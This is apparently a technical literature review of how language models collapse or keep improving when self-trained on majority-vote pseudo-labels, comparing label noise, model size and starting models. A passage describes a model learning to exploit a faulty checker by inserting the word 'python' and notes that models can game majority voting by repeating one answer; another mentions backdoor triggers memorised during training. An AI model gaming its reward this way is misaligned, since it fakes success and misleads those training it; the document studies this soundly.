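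Wu and colleagues saw a similar curve when they trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. With moderate noise in the initial labels, the test error fell and then rose. With heavier noise, it fell for longer, as the theory predicts. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to linear models, but an image classifier is very different from a language model that learns from votes.

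The theory seems to fit fine-tuning on generated text better than majority-vote reinforcement learning. For example, it could help explain why most of the models in I-SHEEP gradually lost factual knowledge. It fits Shafayat and colleagues' runs less well, because the model in the theory forgets gradually and has no reward to exploit.

This theory represents model size by p/n, the number of weights per example. Increasing p/n removes noise faster but also speeds up forgetting. In the example above, doubling the number of weights while keeping the other values fixed moves the best round from 2 to 0, so any self-training would make the model worse. On this reading, a larger model should peak earlier.

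That prediction assumes that the extra weights don't help the model represent the real pattern. If they did, the effective s might be higher, which would delay the peak. Raising s from 25 to 100 with the overall signal strength fixed moves the best round from 2 to 5. Wu and colleagues varied p/n in their simulations of linear regression, but in the ResNet-50 experiments they changed only the noise and the number of training examples, not the size of the network.

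## Do larger models last longer because they tolerate wrong labels?

There is no good evidence that larger models last longer because they tolerate wrong labels. The few experiments that vary both label noise and model size show no consistent advantage for larger models. Huang and colleagues' 4B model was still improving when only about half of its pseudo-labels were correct, which seems to suggest such tolerance, but their smaller models had labels of much the same quality.

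A larger model might outlast a smaller one because its votes are right more often, giving it better labels to train on. Or it might have greater label tolerance, meaning that label accuracy can fall further before training on the labels lowers true performance. Training both models on the same labels would separate these explanations, since only an advantage from tolerance would remain. R-Zero doesn't run this test, because each model labels its own problems.

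### R-Zero's label accuracy at three sizes

Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to judge the pseudo-labels at each stage. The last three columns below show the change in average mathematics score over the 15 Solver updates ending at that step.

| Step | Labels correct, 0.6B (%) | Labels correct, 1.7B (%) | Labels correct, 4B (%) | Score change, 0.6B | Score change, 1.7B | Score change, 4B |
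|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 71.0 | +10.62 | +6.48 | +5.48 |
| 30 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | −0.24 | +0.01 | +0.38 |
| 45 | 50.8 | 52.2 | 48.8 | −2.10 | −2.17 | +0.63 |
| 60 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 42.2 | +0.10 | +1.24 | −2.55 |

Label accuracy fell from about 70% to about 44% at every size, and the three models never differed by more than 3.4 points. With samples of 500 questions, a gap that small could be due to chance.

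The similarity in label accuracy is partly due to R-Zero's filter, which selects problems on which each Solver's answers agree to a similar, moderate degree. A 0.6B model might reach that level of agreement on school algebra and a 4B model on competition geometry. Their votes could then be equally accurate even if the 4B model would do far better on the same problems. So although the table shows that the larger model didn't train on noticeably better labels in R-Zero, larger models may still be better at labelling.

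The 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model did not decline until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues concluded from this that label noise was not the only cause of the declines. Whether the 22-point gap reflects a difference in tolerance depends on which labels trained which checkpoint.

The labels listed at step 15 were probably used to train the model up to step 15, not after it. Huang and colleagues call the first set of questions "the questions for the Step 15 training". In another of their tests, the 4B Solver's accuracy rose over the first 15 updates by 11 points on the first set but by only 0.5 and 3 points on the next two. This also suggests that the first set was used in those updates, because a model should improve most on the kind of question it has just trained on.

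On this reading, the 0.6B model gained more than ten points from labels that were 70.6% correct, then lost 0.24 points on labels that were 53.4% correct. The 4B model gained 0.63 points on labels that were 48.8% correct. The apparent difference in tolerance shrinks from 22 points to less than five, and the remaining difference rests on score changes too small to trust.

Alternatively, each row's labels may have trained the model over the following 15 updates. The 0.6B model would then have declined by only 0.24 points on labels that were 70.6% correct. The 1.7B model would have lost 2.17 points with 55.2% of labels correct, and the 4B model would have gained with 56.2% correct. Neither reading supports a large difference in tolerance.

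Huang and colleagues may still be right about label noise, but for a different reason. Either way, the 1.7B model's score partly recovered after step 45, when the labels were worse than during the earlier decline. If label accuracy alone drove the decline, the score should have kept falling.

The 4B results alone would fit a simple threshold in label accuracy. In the version where one 4B model played both roles, label accuracy was 63.4%, 46.6%, 32.6% and 33.8% over four iterations. The score rose by 4.7 points in the first iteration and then fell by 0.4, 1.4 and 1.7. If each set of labels trained the checkpoint listed beside it, every gain in the two versions came with labels at least 48.8% correct, and every loss with labels at most 46.6% correct. But label accuracy mostly fell as training went on, so anything else that got worse over time would produce the same pattern.

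The percentages also depend on the judge. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions per set, 79%, 69% and 63% of the 4B model's labels were marked correct over the first three iterations, compared with 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% with Gemini. The judges differed by 14 points on the third set, about four times the largest difference between model sizes. Some of the generated problems may have no definite answer, in which case neither judge can be right. Claims that a model tolerates 49% accuracy are therefore much less precise than they sound.

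### When noisy rewards still point the right way

A reward can often be wrong and still teach the right lesson on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that do. J is the first rate minus the second. Suppose a checker rewards 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. If half of a model's answers are correct, the average reward is also 0.6. Correct answers earn 0.3 more than this on average, and wrong answers earn 0.3 less. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5, so the noisy reward favours correct answers 60% as strongly. If the checker instead rewarded 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J would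 be −0.2 and training would favour wrong answers.

In this theory, a positive J mostly slows learning, while a negative J makes the model worse. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found roughly this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). With probability p, they reversed the test results for all of the model's answers to a problem at once, so J is 1 − 2p.

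| Share of problems with reversed results | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Late validation score | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so the model still improved a lot when J was only 0.2. At 50%, results varied greatly between runs.

Applying this to voting requires converting label accuracy into J. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and five of them match the pseudo-label. When the label is right, those five are the correct answers. When it is wrong, suppose two of the other five are correct. If half the labels are right, the vote rewards 71% of all correct answers and 38% of all wrong ones, so J is 0.33. At 42% label accuracy, the lowest in R-Zero's table, J is still about 0.21. It reaches zero when label accuracy drops to 29%.

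By this measure, R-Zero's models should have kept learning slowly, but their scores fell. One likely reason is that the theory treats errors as random, whereas every answer to a problem is graded against the same wrong vote. In the example above, the reward is perfect on problems with a right label. On problems with a wrong label, it rewards five of the eight wrong answers and neither of the correct ones, so J is −0.625. If the two kinds of problem don't affect each other equally, the average across problems is a poor guide to what happens.

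Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%. By contrast, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak program tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left scores on other problems about the same. A model can exploit majority voting much like the "python" checker, by repeating one answer.

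Gupta and Joshi also cite a run in which only 37% of majority votes but 92% of rewards were correct at the start. When a model's answers are widely scattered, few of them match a wrong vote, so most wrong answers correctly receive no reward. In R-Zero, a wrong label passes the filter only if at least three of the ten answers match it, so the same label accuracy probably produces less accurate rewards there than in that run.

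### How much noise a 4B model can withstand

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, the same base model used in R-Zero's 4B run. They trained it on 800 competition-style problems with an answer key, replacing some of the correct answers with wrong ones. In one version, the wrong labels were answers the model had just produced. In the other, they were strings it was unlikely to write.

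| Average score on six mathematics tests (%) | Untrained | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the model produces | 24.8 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Labels it almost never produces | 24.8 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 36.2 |

A wrong label does little harm if the model never produces that answer, because every answer then gets zero reward and the problem has no effect on training. A wrong voted label is always the more harmful kind, because it comes from the model's own answers. Even so, the model gained about ten points with 70% of its labels wrong, and fell below its starting score only at 90%.

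R-Zero's 4B model declined when about 58% of its labels were wrong, so it seems to have been much less tolerant of them than the same model was here. One explanation is that a model learns more from an answer key's correct labels than from correct votes, because the key can correct it on problems it usually gets wrong, while a correct vote only confirms the answer it already gives most often.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how well the model already performs. R-Zero's model had already improved by training on better labels before its score fell. In Yang and colleagues' table, a model trained with 10% wrong labels scores 38.2, and one trained with 70% wrong labels scores 35.0. Moving a model from the first set of labels to the second might lower its score by a few points, even though either set would help an untrained model. So a decline in a late iteration doesn't show that label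 accuracy has fallen below some fixed level needed for training to help.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, reporting no safe level of noise and measurable losses with 20% to 30% of labels wrong. But those losses are relative to training on clean labels, so a model can lose several points and still improve with training. The result is therefore compatible with a high label tolerance in the sense used here.

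Yang and colleagues explain tolerance by the way learning carries over between problems. In their analysis, training improves the model's answers on wrongly labelled problems as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

γC / (γC + W),

where C and W are the average strengths of the updates from correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning on the former helps with the latter. If C and W are equal, the limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. A larger model could tolerate more noise if its learning carried over better. However, the proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. A wrong majority vote usually means the opposite, so the formula doesn't cover the labels that matter most in self-training.

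### Bad problems in a live self-play loop

In self-play, unlike in the experiments above, wrong labels can affect which problems come next. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect in this setting. It used Qwen3-4B-Base both to write short Python programs and, as the Solver, to predict their output. The Solver gave 16 answers, and the reward for each was the share of the 16 that agreed with it.

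A filter, called a gate, ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. With this strict filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to 67%, close to the 71% it reached when the reward used the programs' real outputs. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested, including the one based on real outputs. Some programs printed something different on each run, so even the real output was not a reliable answer.

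Pu and colleagues then let through a random share of the programs that failed the check.

| Failed programs admitted | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting outputs (%) | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 0.4 |

On a broader mix of coding tests, the score dropped below its starting level only when the filter admitted 70% of failed programs. Pu and colleagues describe this as a later collapse, but training had already lost almost all of its benefit when the filter admitted 40%. The score at that setting was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% at the start and 61.9% under the strict filter.

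They treat the filter as a checker whose J is one minus the share of failed programs it admits. J was still 0.6 when output prediction collapsed, so they conclude that self-play tolerates much less noise than training on fixed problems. This is plausible, because bad programs influence the model that writes the next ones. But the comparison is loose, because their J describes which problems enter training, while Rad and colleagues' J describes which answers earn a reward.

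The share of bad problems in the training set depends on how many proposed programs fail the check, as well as on the leak rate. With a 40% leak, if 60 of every 100 proposed programs fail, the filter admits 24 of them along with the 40 good ones, and 38% of the training set is bad. If 90 fail, it admits 36 bad programs and 10 good ones, and the bad share is 78%. The bad share can therefore grow during a run even though the leak rate stays the same, which may explain why the change between 20% and 40% leaks was so abrupt.

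A second test used a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Without a filter, training on agreement still lowered accuracy, from 53% to 18% in the worst run, while training on the correct results left it roughly unchanged. Rewarding agreement can therefore cause a collapse even when no problem is ambiguous.

R-Zero's filter has no such check. Larger Challengers might write fewer problems that lack a definite answer, which would improve the training data without making the Solver more tolerant of wrong labels. Pu and colleagues tested only the 4B model, so their results don't show whether this happens.

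### Varying noise and size together

In the most direct test of tolerance, Plesner and colleagues repeated their reversed-reward experiment with Qwen3-4B and concluded that the results don't show either the 4B or the 8B model to be more robust. With 5% of problems affected, both models did about as well as they had with clean rewards. With 40% affected, the 4B model's best score was 0.804 and the 8B model's was 0.769, but further 8B runs raised that model's average to about 0.817, above the 4B model's score.

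Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested wrong labels closer to those produced when a majority vote picks a wrong answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, replacing some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models deteriorated once half were wrong, and so did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links).

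Size doesn't explain this pattern. The main Qwen runs in mathematics and science used small models, while the graph puzzles required Qwen2.5-Math-7B because smaller models could not solve any of them. The 7B model was less tolerant of wrong labels on an unfamiliar task than smaller models from the same family were on familiar ones. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the answer key with majority votes, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on science problems, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved briefly, then collapsed after 500 updates. The two models had different training, so this result isn't evidence that smaller models last longer, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that larger ones do.

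Models of similar size can also differ widely in how well they tolerate wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, about four points below its score with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where J is 0.4.

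The idea that larger models produce better labels has slightly more support. Plesner and colleagues also trained the 8B model on rewards from another language model, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass its tests. With a 30B judge, the 8B model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4B judge, it reached only 0.704. They ran each version once, and the judges assessed programs instead of voting on answers. The model being trained was the same size in both runs, so the difference came from the judge or from chance, not from the learner's tolerance for errors.

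## Does extra capacity delay collapse or speed up memorisation of errors?

Larger models memorise training data faster, but there is little evidence that this makes them collapse sooner in a self-training loop, or that their extra capacity protects them. The best-known theory predicts either effect, depending on how large the model is compared with its training set.

Extra capacity may delay collapse by giving a large model room to store a wrong answer as an isolated exception. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, but its pseudo-label is 41. A model with spare capacity might learn to answer 41 on that problem alone, while a smaller one might have to change a rule that it uses on many others. On the other hand, if a larger model learns more from each example, it would also learn more from the wrong ones. It would then settle on its errors after fewer rounds, and its later votes would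 confirm them.

He and colleagues found that smaller models outlasted larger ones in their majority-vote runs, and suggested that greater capacity had made the larger models more sensitive to noisy rewards. That is possible, but the runs show only which models failed first, and the models differed in more than capacity.

### Model size and the interpolation threshold

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Their model predicts a number from d input features. Real labels follow the true pattern plus some noise, and synthetic labels follow a somewhat different pattern. The average squared gap between the two patterns, c², measures how bad the synthetic data are. The test error is then

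B + V + ζ,

where B is the error from missing part of the true pattern, V is the error from noise, and ζ is the extra error from learning the synthetic pattern.

With plenty of data, ζ is about p²c², where p is the synthetic share of the training set. If 10% of the data are synthetic and c² is 1, the error can't fall below 0.01, no matter how much more of the same mixture one adds. The paper calls this strong collapse and warns that one synthetic example in a thousand can cause it. At that share, though, the minimum error is only a millionth of c², which would rarely matter in practice.

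To study size, Dohmatob and colleagues gave the model m random combinations of the features and let it learn one weight for each. The interpolation threshold is the size at which the model can fit its training data exactly, wrong labels included. Here that happens when m equals n, the number of training examples. In the simplest case, with only synthetic data, more features than examples and no penalty on large weights, their result reduces to

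ζ = c² (m/d) [1 + (d − m)/(n − m)] when m is below n, and

ζ = c² (n/d) [1 + (d − n)/(m − n)] when m is above n.

With 500 examples, 2,000 features and c² = 1, the formulas give:

| Model size m | 50 | 100 | 250 | 450 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error ζ | 0.13 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 7.2 | Infinite | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Both predictions appear on this curve. The harm from synthetic data increases with model size up to 500 and decreases beyond it. At the threshold of 500, only one set of weights fits every example, and those weights are usually extreme and give wild predictions on other inputs. A much larger model can fit the examples exactly in many ways, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights.

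A small model can have a small ζ and still perform poorly, because it may miss most of the true pattern. In simulations with 500 examples, Dohmatob and colleagues found that very small models never did best. Larger models did best when the synthetic data were accurate, and medium-sized models did best when the data were inaccurate.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the finding in a simpler form, describing larger generative models as "more prone to amplifying" collapse. In this theory, that is true only below the threshold.

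### Three sizes of GPT-2

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models. They trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on simple children's stories and used it to generate a synthetic set ten times as large. They then trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on the synthetic stories alone. The largest had 204 million parameters.

The deeper models predicted the test stories better after training on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but the shallower ones did better past about 30 billion. The paper attributes this to the interpolation threshold, with extra depth helping until the dataset became too large for the models. The phrase "beyond the interpolation threshold" is easy to misread because in the paper's abstract it means that the model is large for its data, but in this experiment it means that the dataset is large for the model.

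The models were probably on the same side of the threshold throughout. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the 24-layer model, that is about 730 million bits, or 0.07 bits for each of 10 billion tokens. Unless most of those tokens were repeats, even this model was far too small to fit the stories exactly. A simpler explanation is that the deeper models, given enough data, copied the generator's faults more closely.

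The largest model was also less than twice the size of the smallest. The size comparison used only synthetic stories, so it doesn't show how the three models would have ranked after equally long training on the original stories.

### From one round to many

A single round of training can show whether a given set of bad labels hurts a large model more than a small one, but not when performance will peak in a self-training loop, because the loop's labels change each round and depend on the model that generated them. The theory above uses the same c² for every model size, even though a larger model in a loop might generate better labels for itself.

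Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a repeated version without varying model size. When almost all the data are synthetic, the error after t rounds is about c₀² + tE, where c₀² is the initial gap between the patterns and E is the ordinary error from noisy labels. If half the data stay real, the error instead settles at about 1.33E.

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, do vary size in a repeated loop, though only above the threshold. Each round refits a linear model to the same n inputs. The labels are a blend, with weight w on fresh real labels and 1 − w on the previous model's predictions plus new noise. If γ is the number of weights per example, the long-run error in the simplest case is

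σ² × [w² + (1 − w)²] / [w(2 − w)] × 1/(γ − 1) + b(1 − 1/γ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and b is the squared size of the true weights. The part with σ² is accumulated noise, which shrinks as the model grows. The part with b is the error from whatever the inputs can't reveal about the true pattern. It grows with the model, but it would be the same if every label were real. Setting σ² and b to 1 gives:

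| Weight on real labels | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (the best value) | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 17.2 | 6.4 |

Extra capacity helps a great deal when real labels are scarce but hardly matters when they are plentiful. With no real labels, the error keeps growing at every model size, though more slowly in larger models. Each round adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the error. If σ² is 1, that is 1 when γ is 2 and 0.11 when γ is 10.

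This seems to contradict the regression theory of Wu and colleagues, in which extra weights made a model forget sooner. In both theories, larger models remove or dilute noise better. The results differ because Wu and colleagues draw new inputs every round, so the model loses whatever those inputs don't cover, while Garg and colleagues reuse the same inputs, so the model loses nothing further. R-Zero generates new problems every iteration, which is closer to the setting in which larger models forget sooner.

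Neither theory includes votes or rewards, and both concern linear models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that another linear-regression result on collapse may not apply to modern generative models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give a reason for caution in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations and tracked compositionality, roughly how regularly the models built larger meanings from smaller parts. Compositionality rose and then fell. It rose even when the starting data were already as regular as possible, so removing noise could not have caused the rise. Both models have seven billion parameters, so the experiment does not test the effect of size.

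One language-model study, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025), does compare sizes. They fine-tuned Pythia models, a family trained on identical data, on mixtures of outside examples and the models' own unfiltered output. They report that the 12B model tolerated about twice the share of synthetic data that the 410M model did. This is weak evidence that size protects a model during repeated self-training, because they compared sizes after only one round and ran further rounds only on the 6.9B model. The size comparison mostly used mathematics problems at synthetic shares of 0%, 20% and 30%, which are too few settings to establish a factor of two. They also claim that a model's confidence becomes unreliable two to three generations before its accuracy drops, but none of their runs went past three rounds.

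### Memorisation at different sizes

The evidence that larger models memorise more is much firmer. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that each tenfold increase in model size adds a similar amount to the share of training text a model can reproduce. A tenfold increase in how often a text is repeated in the training data had the same kind of effect. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models also memorise faster during training.

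Size also affects what a model memorises. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) compared models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The category associated with rarer text made up 4.49% of everything the smallest model memorised and 11.34% of everything the largest memorised. Wrong pseudo-labels might fall into that category if they are one-off errors that follow no general rule.

More recent measurements suggest that the increase may be abrupt. *Democratizing AI* trained models on Wikipedia pages, then checked how many pages they could reproduce exactly.

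In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models of 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of the documents on average after up to six passes, while Llama 2 70B memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 70B memorised 67%. A 405B model memorised more slowly than the 70B models, probably because all the models used the same training settings.

Most self-training experiments use models at the lower end of that range, where the differences in memorisation were small. Liang and colleagues' 72B model is an exception, and it peaked last. If fast memorisation of errors caused early collapse, this model should have been among the first to peak. The comparison is loose, however, because reproducing a whole document is much harder than repeating a short wrong answer.

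Lack of storage probably does not explain why small models peak early. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, can hold about 2.2 billion bits. One R-Zero iteration gives the Solver roughly 9,600 rewards of 0 or 1, which carry at most 9,600 bits, so the model has room for over 200,000 times as much.

It is also doubtful that large models have spare capacity for memorising text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise their training text until they are full, then start replacing specific details with general patterns. Developers usually train models on far more text than the models can store, so a pretrained model of any size may already be full. The largest model in these tests had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the estimate is rough for bigger ones.

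The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) added bad data to the training sets of small models with 2 to 16 layers. Some of it contained backdoors, which are triggers that change the model's output. The models memorised every backdoor within five passes through the data, but memorised randomly altered examples more gradually. The worst majority-vote collapses resemble a backdoor more than a long list of separate mistakes, because the model gives one answer to almost every problem, and that rule takes hardly any capacity to learn.

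### When memorising a few answers is harmless

Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without collapsing. They varied the number of training problems, and their 1.7B model stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

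They measured drift from the starting model as the KL divergence over whole responses. It was 0.057 after training on 32 problems, about half as much as on 512. Their explanation is that a model with few problems overfits locally, changing its answers to those problems but not how it solves others, whereas a larger set forces changes that affect everything the model does.

A harsher test by He and colleagues supports this. They chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 updates, none of the voted labels was correct, and the model was giving wrong answers to these problems more consistently. Yet its scores on AMC and the 2024 AIME improved, and it did not collapse.

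The model may have drifted less simply because it had almost stopped changing. Votes on so few problems may soon become unanimous and leave nothing to learn, as Shafayat and colleagues suspected of their AIME runs. Counting the updates that still changed the model would help settle this. The drift measurement can't, because it doesn't show how much the model changed on problems outside each run's own training set.

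Every run used the same 1.7B model, so the experiment can't show how model size affects collapse. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems could move either way in a larger model. A 4B model might stay stable on 512 problems if it keeps errors more isolated, or collapse on 128 if it learns errors faster or applies them more widely.

### Varying size and the number of problems together

Distinguishing between these possibilities would require training models of several sizes from one family, perhaps 0.6B to 8B, on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 problems, with several seeds for each combination. Every model should receive the same fixed labels, including a known share of wrong ones. If each model's labels came from voting over its own answers, a larger model might collapse later only because its labels were more accurate.

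At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure the model's accuracy on unseen problems and how often it repeated the wrong labels on mislabelled training problems. They would also need to measure how often it gave the wrong label on similar mislabelled problems left out of training, since a model may make a common mistake without having memorised it.

If extra capacity protects a model, larger models should lose less accuracy on unseen problems for the same number of memorised errors. If fast memorisation is the danger, they should memorise the errors sooner and lose accuracy at about the same time. Both could be true, and when accuracy peaks would then depend on which effect was stronger. If accuracy fell when the model had memorised few of the wrong labels, the cause would more likely be a shift shared across problems, as in Ding's theory.

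The researchers would then need to repeat the runs with new votes at every update. Fixed labels made training much more stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, so a model that does not collapse with fixed labels might still do so when its own errors feed back into the labels.

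## Is size the cause, or the starting model and the training settings?

In the experiments published so far, the starting model and the training settings affect when collapse begins at least as much as size does. He and colleagues compared seven models, and one with seven billion parameters collapsed at step 34 while another of the same size collapsed at step 245. But when they compared two sizes of the same general-purpose model, the larger one lasted somewhat longer, so size may also have its own effect.

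### How the Model Collapse Step works

The Model Collapse Step is the point in majority-vote training when reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. Five agree on the same wrong answer, which becomes the pseudo-label, two are wrong in other ways and one is correct. The two other wrong answers correctly receive no reward, but the five matching answers are wrongly rewarded and the correct one is not. Reward accuracy is therefore 25% even though the pseudo-label is wrong. It drops below 1% only when nearly every answer matches the vote and nearly every vote is wrong, so crossing that threshold marks the end of a collapse. Test performance peaks earlier, and the interval between the two may differ from model to model.

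He and colleagues propose the measure as an efficient way to choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning, and they say it needs no true answers. That seems to conflict with the definition, which compares each reward with the true one. A developer without the true answers could instead watch for the vote reward to reach its maximum, but this would give false alarms, because votes became nearly unanimous in He and colleagues' run on 32 problems and the model did not collapse.

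### Seven models compared

The table lists the seven base models in the order they collapsed under the default settings. The last column is each model's improvement on the 2024 AIME after one pass through the DAPO problems with correct answers.

| Model | Size | Collapse step, default settings | Collapse step, mini-batch of 1 | Gain with correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 7B | 34 | 22 | 0.42 |
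| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 40 | 14 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5B | 160 | 19 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 221 | 112 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 245 | 128 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 280 | 172 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 383 | 195 | 17.08 |

Under the default settings, the three models with fewer than two billion parameters lasted 220 steps on average, compared with 176 for the four with seven or eight billion. The larger models' average is low because OLMo-2 and Llama failed early.

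The larger model lasted longer in both pairs that can be compared within a family. Under the default settings, Qwen2.5-7B outlasted Qwen2.5-1.5B by 24 steps, and Qwen3-8B outlasted Qwen3-1.7B by 103. With a mini-batch of 1, the leads shrink to 16 and 23 steps. Each pair spans a nearly fivefold difference in size. Under the default settings, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at about the same size added 59 steps for the small models and 138 for the large ones, more than the 24 steps gained by moving from the small Qwen2.5 model to the large one.

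These pairs conflict with the separate size comparison by He and colleagues, in which Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-3B outlasted OctoThinker-8B. If both sets of runs are reliable, Qwen3-4B collapsed first, then the 1.7B, then the 8B, so the time to collapse did not consistently rise or fall with size. The order was different in R-Zero, where the 4B model peaked later than the 1.7B.

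The 24-step lead in Qwen2.5 could easily be chance, because a larger difference between two models reversed in another experiment. In the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed 61 steps before the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the other experiment, the mathematics model was more stable, and the general model's self-assigned reward had reached its maximum by step 180.

### The link with supervised gains

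Models that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers. Under the default settings, ranking the models by collapse time or by this gain gives the same order, apart from one tie. He et al. attribute this to the model's "prior", meaning how well its confidence matches its correctness before training. If a model's most common answers are usually right, majority voting gives mostly correct rewards for longer. Such a model probably also produces enough correct answers for supervised training to reinforce.

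The explanation that models with stronger priors collapse later is plausible but partly circular, because the collapse step is also the measure of the prior. The link between collapse step and supervised gain is a real finding, but it is less certain than seven matching results suggest, because the models come from only four families or generations. If both quantities depend mostly on the family or generation, the four groups would rank in the same order on both by chance one time in 24.

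The match is also weaker under the settings that reduce the computation needed for the measure. With a mini-batch of 1, finding the collapse step takes 5.6 times fewer generated tokens than supervised training, but the order of the three weakest models changes. The rank correlation with supervised gains (1 means the same order) falls from 0.99 to 0.86. A simpler measure, the gap between how often a model solves an AIME problem at least once in 256 attempts and how often it does so in one, does almost as well, at 0.85.

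Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but it collapsed later and gained almost four times as much from correct answers.

### Different starting models of the same size

Further training before the self-training loop begins can change the outcome even when model size is fixed. He and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on solutions written by its much larger R1 model. The ordinary model's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while the distilled model's stayed above 80% throughout. Because the distilled model gained some of its ability from a larger model, its parameter count alone describes it poorly.

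Llama models of the same size also collapsed at different times. Of the four 8B versions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed first, by step 40, followed by the mathematics-trained OctoThinker-8B, a version fine-tuned on worked examples, and finally Meta's instruction-tuned model. But extra training did not always help. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and its base model both reached the maximum self-assigned reward by step 180.

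One possible reason is that further training often makes a model more confident. In Ding's theory, the number of problems a model can train on before it collapses is proportional to 1/ln(F*/F₀), where F₀ and F* are the starting and greatest possible strengths of the self-reinforcing push. Raising the starting confidence from 60% to 70% makes that number about five times as large, and raising it to 75% makes it about 27 times as large. A modest difference in confidence between two starting models could therefore determine whether a given training set causes collapse. These figures assume two possible answers and three samples per vote. The theory also predicted collapse poorly, even in a small network.

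In the experiments by He and colleagues, the base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner, as Ding would expect. But He and colleagues regard entropy as a consequence of sharpening and think it cannot predict stability by itself. Their runs can't settle the disagreement, because distillation and fine-tuning probably changed both the model's confidence and its accuracy. A useful test would include a model that is confident but often wrong. Under Ding's theory, it should resist a collapse to one shared answer, while He and colleagues would expect it to do badly.

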